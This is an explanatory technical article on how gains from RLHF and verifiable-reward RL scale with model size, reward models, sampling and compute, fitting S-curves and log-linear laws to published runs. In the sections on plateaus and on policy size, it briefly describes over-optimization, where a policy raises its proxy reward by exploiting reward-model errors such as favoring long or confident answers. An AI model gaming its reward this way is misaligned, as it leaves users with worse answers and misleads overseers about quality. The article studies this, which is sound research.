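# How RLHF gains scale with model size, data and compute

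## What is scaled in RLHF and how the gain is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its own answers. A developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and then usually fine-tunes it on example answers. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces the SFT model. Then, in RLHF, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

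OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write model answers and rank alternative ones. They trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning (RL) to optimize the language model against the second model's scores. The datasets were tiny by pretraining standards, with about 13,000 prompts with written answers, 33,000 with rankings and 31,000 for RL.

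Pretraining has well-tested rules for how much a bigger model or more data will help. RLHF has more variables to scale: the size of the model being trained, the size of the reward model that scores its answers, the number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the number of training steps. Scaling each one takes different amounts of resources, and how much it helps depends partly on the metric.

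### One update, step by step

An RLHF run involves up to four models. The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model is a frozen copy of the initial policy, usually the SFT model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Some algorithms add a critic, which estimates the policy's expected reward.

For each update, the policy samples n complete answers, or rollouts, to every prompt in a batch. The reward model, or an automatic check, then scores every answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 answers per update.

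Raw scores are hard to compare across prompts, because a middling score on a hard prompt may be a triumph and the same score on an easy one a failure. So the algorithm turns each score r into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the others for the same prompt:

Â_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / (std(r_1, …, r_n) + δ)

Here std is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The scores may come from a reward model, as in *OR Else* (2026), or from a correctness check that outputs 1 or 0, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). Suppose four answers get 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and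 the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If only one of sixteen answers is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, whereas if half are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. This may matter little in practice, since Khatri and colleagues got about the same performance whether they divided by the prompt's standard deviation, the whole batch's, or neither.

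The update itself raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Two brakes keep it from going too far. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value within one update. The other brake is a penalty on distance from the reference model, so that training in effect maximizes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

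where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. With automatic checks of correctness the worry is smaller, and Khatri and colleagues left the penalty out, in line with other large training reports. After the update, the policy samples fresh answers to new prompts and the loop repeats. The number of repeats is M, the update steps.

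Most of the evidence comes from training with one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a critic, typically about as large as the policy, and computes the advantage from the gap between the reward and the critic's estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops the critic and uses the average score of the group of answers as the baseline, as in the formula above.

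The choice of algorithm seems to have little effect on benchmark scores. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a policy of 9 billion (9B) parameters with both algorithms, using reward models of 9B and 32B and either 4 or 16 samples per prompt. Average scores on five benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 points between the algorithms, while gains over the SFT model ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points. However, GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and made its answers longer.

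### Learned and verifiable rewards

The loop runs identically whatever produces the scores, which makes it tempting to pool results that do not belong together.

A learned reward comes from a reward model. For preference data, developers usually train this model on pairs of answers with the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. The difference between two answers' scores then represents the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other. Noise in people's preferences also affects the reward model. In the InstructGPT project, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

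A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. The check can still be wrong in edge cases, but the policy has no model of human preferences to exploit.

Studies that train on mathematics or code may still use a learned reward. Hou and colleagues trained largely on mathematics and code, but their scores came from a reward model trained on both human preferences and correctness labels. *DeepSeekMath* also used a reward model, trained on labels from a rule that checked correctness.

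The difference matters for scaling because extra optimization against a learned reward raises the score but may not improve quality. With over 200,000 training prompts, Hou and colleagues saw the reward climb steadily through training, while accuracy on mathematics and coding benchmarks rose early and then nearly flattened. They suspected errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the optimization method. Such a flat curve is therefore poor evidence that RL on checkable answers would flatten at the same point.

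Caution is due in the other direction too, because pass-or-fail checks exist for only some of what people ask. About 57% of the InstructGPT prompts were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering. A pass-or-fail check also gives no direction when every answer fails, whereas a reward model can usually rank even bad answers. So the best number of samples per prompt, or the best prompt difficulty, could easily differ between the two kinds of signal.

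### What a run costs

The simplest measure of an RL run's size is its sampling compute, the total number of rollouts:

C = prompts per batch × n × M

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, use this measure because nobody can reliably predict the length of the policy's answers before a run. In a separate study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained for 200 steps with 512 prompts per step and 16 samples per prompt, or about 1.6 million rollouts.

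A rollout from a 200B model takes far more compute than one from a 1B model, and a 16,000-token chain of reasoning takes far more than a short reply, so comparing RL with pretraining requires counting arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) gives the usual rule that a forward pass, which produces or scores text, takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. A training pass takes about 6, because the backward pass that computes the gradients takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass.

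A run with sizes like those in Hou and colleagues' study might have 200,000 prompts, 4 answers per prompt, a 9B policy, a 9B reference model, a 32B reward model and no critic. If every answer has 1,000 tokens and is used for training once, the run has 800 million tokens, not counting the prompts, and each token goes through four steps.

| Work | Operations per token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Policy samples the answer | 2 × 9 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 |
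| Reference model scores it for the KL penalty | 2 × 9 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Reward model scores it | 2 × 32 billion | 5.1 × 10^19 |
| Policy trains on it | 6 × 9 billion | 4.3 × 10^19 |
| All | 154 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |

Pretraining a 9B model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 9 billion × 10 trillion, or 5.4 × 10^23 operations. The RLHF run uses about 0.02% as many. The reward model accounts for the largest share of the run's compute, even though it isn't trained during the run. Replacing it with an automatic check that takes little compute would cut the run's total by about 40%. Adding a 9B critic that scores and trains on every token would increase the total by nearly half.

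Answer length affects the compute estimate most. At 16,000 tokens per answer, the same 800,000 rollouts would take somewhat more than 16 times as much compute, because the 2-and-6 rule leaves out attention, the work of relating each token to the earlier ones. *CWM* (2025) puts that extra term at 6 × sequence length × model width × number of layers per training token. For a 9B model with a width of 4,096 and 40 layers, it adds about 2% at 1,000 tokens and about 30% at 16,000, so estimates for long-reasoning models that ignore it are too low.

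Some studies report compute in GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run, which includes idle time. Khatri and colleagues reached the same performance with far fewer GPU-hours by overlapping generation and training, largely because the processors waited less. Most of that reduction would not show up in a count of operations.

Accounting conventions also differ, which can change what share of a model's training is attributed to RL. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimating cumulative training compute includes the forward passes that generated non-public synthetic data, even for samples it discarded. On a natural reading, that covers every rollout. The guidelines do not require developers to count the training of reward models or critics. The Frontier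 Model Forum, an industry body, advises in its *Issue Brief* on training compute that developers also leave out discarded versions of the model, so a developer that made five RL attempts and shipped one would count only that one.

### Yardsticks of gain

The most direct measure of the gain from RLHF is the human win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer the trained model's answer to a baseline's. A win rate means little unless the baseline is stated. Ouyang and colleagues compared all their models with one fixed baseline, the 175B SFT model. In head-to-head tests, labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

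Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, put win rates on an open-ended scale. A lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 71% win rate is a lead of about 156 points and an 85% win rate is a lead of about 301.

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so many experiments substitute a gold reward, a score from a more trusted judge (often a larger reward model) that training never optimizes. Training instead optimizes a score called the proxy reward. On tasks with known answers, experiments usually measure benchmark accuracy. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benchmark score is the average over problems.

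Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, which a model solves 30% and 5% of the time. If RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, while pass@64 falls from about 98% to 50%. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. But on a planning task that the starting model rarely solved, RL raised both, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

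Even with one set of results, the arithmetic of "gain" can decide which model benefited most. Here are three invented models, each with a win rate against the same fixed opponent before and after RL:

| Model | Win rate | Gain in points | Cut in losses | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% → 50% | **10** | 17% | 70 |
| B | 90% → 95% | 5 | **50%** | 130 |
| C | 5% → 12% | 7 | 7% | **165** |

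Which of two models gains more from RLHF can depend on how the gain is measured. Relative error reduction, which on a benchmark is the fraction of wrong answers eliminated, makes gains look larger for models that start near the top, while percentage points favor models that start in the middle and have more room to improve. Large models tend to start higher than small ones, so a finding that they "gain less" from RLHF may be true in percentage points but false in relative error, even on the same data.

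### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a simple equation, fitted to experiments, that relates performance to a resource such as model size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error on text falls as a power law in each of these resources when the other two are not the bottleneck. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the error by about 0.95. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, which made them useful for planning.

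RL results rarely cover a comparable range. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so researchers often fit S-shaped curves that level off. A curve can easily fit a finished run well without predicting new results. To test prediction, researchers fit the curve to only the early part of a run, or only to smaller runs, and check it against results left out of the fit. Khatri and colleagues ran this test using verifiable mathematics rewards. They fitted a curve to an 8B model's progress up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and the run then followed the extrapolated curve closely to 100,000.

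A curve that closely fits the progress so far does not necessarily predict later progress well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used a simplified mathematical model of RL to show that an S-shaped curve and a straight line, plotted against the logarithm of compute, can both approximate progress locally, even though the S-shaped curve eventually levels off and the line keeps climbing. They also tested how well fitted curves predicted performance later in training, and found that the reliability of the predictions varied with the mix of training problems and the kind of task.

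A developer can use the curve from one run, with the model and prompts fixed, to forecast the effect of more of the same training. The curve doesn't show whether a larger policy would have gained more, or whether the same compute would have done better as more samples per prompt. Answering those questions requires separate runs that change one thing at a time, and these take a lot of compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours just to study how to divide sampling compute.

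## Performance as a function of training compute

For a single run, with the starting model, the prompts and the algorithm fixed, Khatri and colleagues described the policy's progress with this S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the average pass rate on held-out problems after the run has used compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. The asymptote A is the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute, so A − R₀ is the largest possible gain. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of that gain, and B determines how steep the curve is around that point. The curve, plotted against the logarithm of compute, rises slowly at first, speeds up in the middle and then flattens over a long stretch.

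With A = 0.61 and B = 2, close to the values that Khatri and colleagues fitted for their standard recipe, and an invented R₀ of 0.20, the pass rate at C_mid is 0.405. Doubling the compute raises it to 0.528, a second doubling to 0.586, and a third to 0.604, for gains of about 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. The third doubling takes four times as much extra compute as the first and adds about a seventh as much to the pass rate.

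Rearranging the formula makes the role of B clearer:

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. Each doubling of compute quadruples that ratio if B is 2 and doubles it if B is 1. At eight times C_mid, a run with B = 2 has made 98% of its eventual gain and a run with B = 1 has made 89%. B and C_mid determine how fast a run approaches its ceiling, and A is the height of that ceiling, so a recipe can approach its ceiling quickly and still have a low one.

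### The experiments behind the curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to test whether real runs follow this curve. Most of the runs trained an 8B model on Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 math problems, with a verifiable reward for the final answer. They held out 1,000 of the problems, and every 100 training steps they sampled 16 answers to each and recorded the pass rate. More compute meant more passes over the same training problems, so the fitted ceiling is specific to one model and one set of problems.

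Most of the fits excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours. In that stretch, roughly the first pass through the data, the reward rises quickly and almost in a straight line, and unstable recipes often stall or fluctuate. For stable runs, excluding it made little difference. The longest run had a fitted ceiling of 0.645 either way.

The researchers first compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 16,000 GPU-hours, alongside variants that each reversed one choice. They fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of each of these runs and checked it against the rest. Finally, they did longer runs with bigger batches, longer answers, a larger model or added coding problems, including the 100,000 GPU-hour run forecast from its first half. The forecasts remained accurate across all of these runs.

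A power law estimated the ceiling of the longest run much less accurately than the S-shaped curve did. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the policy would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead gave 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the actual run flattened out near 0.65. Far above C_mid, the S-curve reduces to A minus a shrinking power of compute, which is the same form as the power law. The two differ earlier in the run, which a power law describes badly.

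Still, the forecasts were easier than they sound, because the runs had already made most of their gains. For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, which was forecast from its first 50,000, the fitted values (C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and B of 1.70) imply that it had made 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point and would have made 98% by the end. The second 50,000 GPU-hours could add at most about 0.03 to the pass rate. ScaleRL's standard runs had similarly made 90% of their eventual gain by 8,000 GPU-hours. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the curve can predict where a slowing run will level off, but much weaker evidence about a run that is still climbing steeply.

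Even at this scale, three independent runs of the same recipe had fitted ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences within 0.02 as noise.

### Raising the ceiling or getting there sooner

Arithmetic precision had the largest single effect on the ceiling. Large RL systems usually run two programs, one optimized for generating answers and one for training, which compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training objective depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small rounding errors distort the update. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision in both programs raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

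The loss function also affected final performance. The starting recipe used the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit. Two alternatives, CISPO and GSPO, both ended well above DAPO. CISPO lets tokens past the limit keep contributing to the update with a capped weight, and GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer. DAPO's ceiling also depended on the clipping limit, rising and then falling as the limit loosened, whereas CISPO gave about the same results across a wide range of limits.

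Bigger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling too, at a price in speed:

| ScaleRL run on the 8B model | Ceiling A | GPU-hours to half the gain | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 answers per update | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| 768 answers per update (standard) | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 2,048 answers per update | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| 768 answers, limit raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |

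The difference between 512 and 768 answers is well within the noise. The other two changes each raise the ceiling by 0.035, but runs that use them take over four times as long to reach the midpoint. If every run started from the hypothetical pass rate of 0.20, the fitted curve for the large batch would overtake the standard one only at about 45,000 GPU-hours, and the curve for longer answers at about 40,000. Comparing these settings at 10,000 GPU-hours would therefore favor the standard one, even though the other two do better in a long run. The best practical reason to fit curves is that the ranking of recipes at a small budget can reverse at a larger one.

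Other choices mostly changed how fast performance approached its ceiling. Overlapping generation with training was one of these, though Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it also moved the ceiling. They report similar ceilings in the main text, but an appendix lists it among the few choices that shift them. Changing how the loss is averaged over tokens and answers had small effects, as did dropping prompts that the policy already solved reliably. Whether a batch of the same size had more prompts or more samples per prompt also made little difference.

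The leave-one-out runs complicate this division. Each run started from the full ScaleRL recipe and undid one choice, and nearly all reached about the same ceiling, within the 0.02 margin. Removing the 32-bit fix, which had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the earlier comparison, now made little difference on the 8B model. Going back to the DAPO loss barely changed the ceiling but slowed improvement, with B falling from 2.01 to 1.77 in fits that held A constant.

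This is probably because the fixes overlap. Rounding errors do the most harm to losses that clip on the probability ratio, so a policy trained with CISPO has less to gain from removing them. The precision fix still helped the larger model in the same study. Each component's effect on the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, and adding up the gains from separate comparisons would overstate the gain from making all the changes together.

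In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Khatri and colleagues warn that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. This follows from the formula if the fitted ceiling is right, but in practice the ceiling is the hardest of the formula's parameters to measure.

### Runs that have not flattened yet

Many RL runs end long before they level off. For these, researchers often use a simpler, log-linear law:

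R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at some chosen reference compute C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derived it as the straight-line approximation to the S-curve around one point. If f is the share of the eventual gain that the policy has already made, the slope there is

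b = ln(10) × B × f × (1 − f) × (A − R₀)

The slope is greatest at the midpoint, where f is one half, and shrinks toward zero at both ends. In the worked example, it is 0.14 per doubling at C_mid and 0.03 at four times C_mid. A shallow slope can therefore mean that a run has barely started or has nearly finished. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess games and then used RL to train them on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a fully correct solution and 0 otherwise. On easy puzzles, some of the strongest models had low slopes because they were already close to their ceilings.

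In the same study's RL experiments, only the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, trained for long enough to level off. Shen and colleagues estimated that finding the ceilings of their larger models would take about ten times as much RL compute per run, so they used the straight line instead.

The table uses invented numbers to show why an early fit can give so little information about the ceiling. It compares the curve from the worked example with a second S-curve, which has a ceiling of 0.90 (with B = 1.77 and a midpoint at 1.62 times the compute), and with the straight line tangent to the first curve at C_mid.

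| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | S-curve, ceiling 0.61 | S-curve, ceiling 0.90 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.121 |
| 1/2 | 0.282 | 0.278 | 0.263 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.528 | 0.615 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.586 | 0.782 | 0.689 |
| 8 | 0.604 | 0.861 | 0.831 |

From a quarter of C_mid up to C_mid, the two S-curves never differ by more than 0.006. Sampling error can be about 0.004 when each measurement uses 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, and real runs also vary from one checkpoint to the next. A researcher who stopped at C_mid could therefore hardly tell a policy that will solve 61% of the problems from one that will solve 90%, though doubling the compute once more would make the difference easy to see.

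AI companies have also published log-linear results. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL training that rewarded correct answers and penalized long thinking. Pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and accuracy on held-out tasks rose smoothly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" on mathematics and coding benchmarks with checkable answers.

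These results make it plausible that well-run RL keeps improving performance over a wide range of compute. They are also consistent with an S-curve, whose middle section is nearly straight. Companies have more reason to publish runs that improve smoothly than runs that stall. Even when performance follows a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor.

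### Forecasting scores on other tasks

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to performance on problems like those used in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested whether either law also works on separate benchmarks, including ones from other domains. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO in two runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The verifiable rewards were a correct final answer in mathematics and the share of ten tests passed in coding. They fitted both laws to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

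Up to step 200, the laws fit about equally well, and the share of variation that each explained (R²) differed by less than 0.04 on every benchmark. Beyond step 200, their predictions diverged, and which law was more accurate depended on the run. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The run with added coding problems started to level off, so the S-curve did better on most benchmarks, while the straight line overestimated scores by a growing margin.

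The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics benchmarks and for the average over all five benchmarks. They were much less reliable for coding and planning, because those scores varied more between checkpoints. The average partly hides this variation, so a developer who can forecast an average score may still be unable to forecast the one ability that matters for a product.

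The fitted ceilings were less trustworthy than the short-range forecasts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted the S-curve twice, once with compute in GPU-hours and once in training steps:

| Benchmark | Math run: score at step 200 | Math run: ceiling, by GPU-hours / by steps | Math and code run: score at step 200 | Math and code run: ceiling, by GPU-hours / by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
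| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.33 | 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.46 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.36 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 0.35 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.38 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.74 |

A ceiling of 1.00 is the highest value that the fitting procedure allowed. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, the fit put the midpoint at over a million GPU-hours, hundreds of times the length of the run, so it effectively found no ceiling. With the added coding problems, the estimate for the same benchmark fell from 0.49 to 0.38 because the horizontal axis changed from GPU-hours to steps, even though the scores were identical. Cheng, Huang and colleagues therefore warn against reading their fitted values of A as long-run limits.

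*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found more stable ceilings in a different setting. It fitted the same S-curve to the cumulative share of training theorems that a system had solved, and the ceiling varied by 1.1% when the researchers dropped part of the data. They still treat the fitted curve as an additional metric, not a substitute for long runs. Their measure also suits the formula unusually well, because a cumulative share can never fall.

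### Why an S-curve might appear

The formula was originally a convenient fit to the data, with no theory of RL behind it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer one explanation for why it works. They model a policy that first chooses a strategy for a problem, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case, and then carries it out. They assume that the policy's ability to carry out strategies stops improving at some point in training, after which only its probability of choosing a valid strategy changes.

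Progress is fastest when the policy has an intermediate probability of sampling a valid strategy. If the probability is low, the policy rarely samples one, so there is little for the reward to reinforce, and if it is already high, it has little room to increase. Performance therefore follows something close to an S-curve as training compute grows.

Real models do seem to shift between strategies. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the model before and after the mathematics run. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers, though such a strategy may have been rare in the original model rather than absent.

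The mathematical result bounds how far each law can deviate from the true path over a limited stretch of training on a single problem, so it is narrower than the claim that RL follows an S-curve. For example, when the chance of choosing a valid strategy rises from 65% to 95%, the error is at most 4.9 percentage points for the S-curve and 1.75 for the straight line. Over most other stretches, the S-curve has the tighter bound. A also doesn't have to equal the score that the policy would reach in the limit. The theory is consistent with the close fits up to step 200, but it doesn't support long-range forecasts from either law.

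### Plateaus, collapses and declines

Even a well-measured plateau may be caused by the training recipe rather than the model. The clearest example is ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that was an early attempt to see how far long training could go. It trained a 1.5B model on a mix of reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards. The original run lasted about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep it stable, the researchers used a KL penalty, periodically reset the reference model and encouraged the policy to give varied answers. The model came to rival larger ones on some benchmarks.

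A later version reached 3,000 steps and then stalled. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training it for another 535 steps, or roughly 8,600 GPU-hours. The mathematics score went from 61.7 to 62.0, the coding score from 52.0 to 52.7, and the reasoning puzzle score from 61.3 to 61.5, though the puzzle score had been higher partway through. Someone fitting an S-curve to this run would have correctly concluded that more of the same training would bring little improvement.

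But when Liu and colleagues restarted from the same 3,000-step model with 512 samples per prompt instead of 16, all three scores rose again, reaching 62.9, 53.5 and 62.8 in slightly less time than the 535 extra steps had taken. The new recipe also used fewer prompts per update and a higher learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of samples. The gains are small, at one to one and a half points, but they show that the model had not reached its limit when the original recipe stopped working.

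A plateau can also appear on one test and not another. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, runs with small batches stopped improving early on outside benchmarks while the pass rate on held-out training problems kept rising, so the curve fitted to that pass rate would not have revealed the plateau. Larger batches avoided the problem, and across the study, higher held-out pass rates generally went with better results on the outside benchmarks. Because the held-out problems closely resemble the training problems, they give a clean curve but are a poor test of whether the policy has learned anything more general.

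Some runs collapse. Khatri and colleagues traced many of their failures to answers cut off by the length limit. Once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, training usually became unstable and performance fell without recovering. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modeled on DeepSeek's version of GRPO after about 6,000. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the S-curve described most RL runs well, but for unstable runs the researchers reported the best score reached before the collapse instead of a fit.

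The formula cannot fit a run in which performance rises and then falls, because R(C) rises at every level of compute whenever A is above R₀ and B is positive. With verifiable rewards this is mostly a minor problem, since such a collapse is a malfunction that better engineering can often prevent.

With a learned reward, over-optimization can make performance decline even when training works as intended. Early in training, the easiest way for the policy to score higher is usually to write better answers, so the proxy reward and the gold reward rise together. As those improvements run out, more of the gain in score comes from the reward model's mistakes, perhaps from overrating long answers or a confident tone. The proxy reward can then follow a perfect S-curve toward its ceiling while the gold reward peaks and then falls. The nearly flat benchmark scores in Hou and colleagues' study may be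 a milder case of this.

A scaling law for learned rewards needs a second term that subtracts from the gain and grows as optimization continues. Without this term, a curve fitted to gold scores will predict a plateau instead of the coming decline if the data end before the peak. Evaluating on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the decline if the same reward model does the scoring, because its mistakes carry over to new prompts.

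## Policy size when the reward comes from human preferences

Studies from several research groups disagree on how the gain from RLHF changes with policy size when the reward is learned from human preferences. The gain grows with size in some studies, and in others it stays about the same or shrinks.

The best-known early results test whether a small model with RLHF can beat a much larger model without it. Suppose that, before RLHF, every doubling of a model's size adds 30 Elo points. A 175B model is about seven doublings larger than a 1.3B model, so it leads by about 210 points. If RLHF adds 250 points to the small model, the small tuned model beats the large untuned one by about 40, whether RLHF would have added 150 points to the large model or 350. A win for the small tuned model therefore means that RLHF helps a lot at that size, but it is no evidence about how the gain changes with size.

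### Small tuned models against large untuned ones

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies of 1.3B and 6.7B parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Paid labelers compared the models' summaries with ones by the posts' writers. They preferred the 1.3B RLHF policy's summaries 61% of the time, but those of a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time. These rates put the smaller model about 127 Elo points ahead.

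The 6.7B RLHF policy did better still, winning about 70% of the time. Some of that came from RLHF making the summaries longer, since labelers tended to favor longer ones. A statistical correction for length lowered the win rate to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

Ouyang and colleagues extended the result from summaries to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers, training InstructGPT models of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters. Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Labelers who had produced none of the training data ranked the models similarly.

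RL doesn't account for all of this win, since InstructGPT had also had supervised fine-tuning and GPT-3 had not. The prompts could also have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were much the same, except that InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger sizes.

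### How the preference gain changes with size

Stiennon and colleagues also published ratings that allow a direct comparison of gains. Their Reddit-trained models summarized news articles, and labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The last column below gives the estimated gain if every summary had been 150 characters long, based on the study's figures for how much each model's rating rose with length.

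| Policy | Rating before RL | Rating after RL | Gain | Average length in characters | Gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 4.26 | 4.86 | 0.60 | 138 → 166 | 0.31 |
| 6.7B | 4.41 | 5.25 | 0.84 | 127 → 175 | 0.54 |

The larger policy gained more, with or without the adjustment for length. However, Stiennon and colleagues made the reward model the same size as the policy, so the 6.7B policy was also trained with a more accurate reward model. The experiment cannot separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model accuracy, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

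Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covers the widest range of sizes, with seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and picked the better reply at each turn, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings. At each size, the baseline was a model trained to behave as if its prompt always contained examples of a helpful assistant, and RL started from that model.

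Elo rose with size for both the baselines and the RLHF models, and RLHF added about the same number of Elo points to small models as to large ones. The same Elo gain would raise the win rate less for models that already won most of their comparisons.

Bai and colleagues connect the parallel lines to a pattern within each run. For much of training, the reward followed

reward ≈ r₀ + k × √KL

where KL is the divergence from the starting policy and r₀ is the starting policy's reward. Larger policies started higher, but the slope k was roughly the same at every size when the same reward models did the training and the scoring.

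The reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence while the policy stays close to its starting point. When training moves the policy a small distance δ in the right direction, the reward rises in proportion to δ, because nobody had optimized the starting policy for this reward. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can never be negative, so it has no term proportional to δ and grows with δ².

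If the slope doesn't depend on size, a developer could forecast a large model's result by training a small policy, measuring its gain and adding that gain to the large model's starting score. Bai and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. The forecast also assumes that both policies move equally far from their starting points, because equal slopes produce equal gains only over equal distances.

The small policies in this study were also at a disadvantage because nearly all the preference data compared answers from 52B models, so the reward models had seen little text like theirs. Small policies were also harder to train stably, and the researchers cut some runs short. With better-matched data, the small policies might have gained more, and the lines might not have been parallel.

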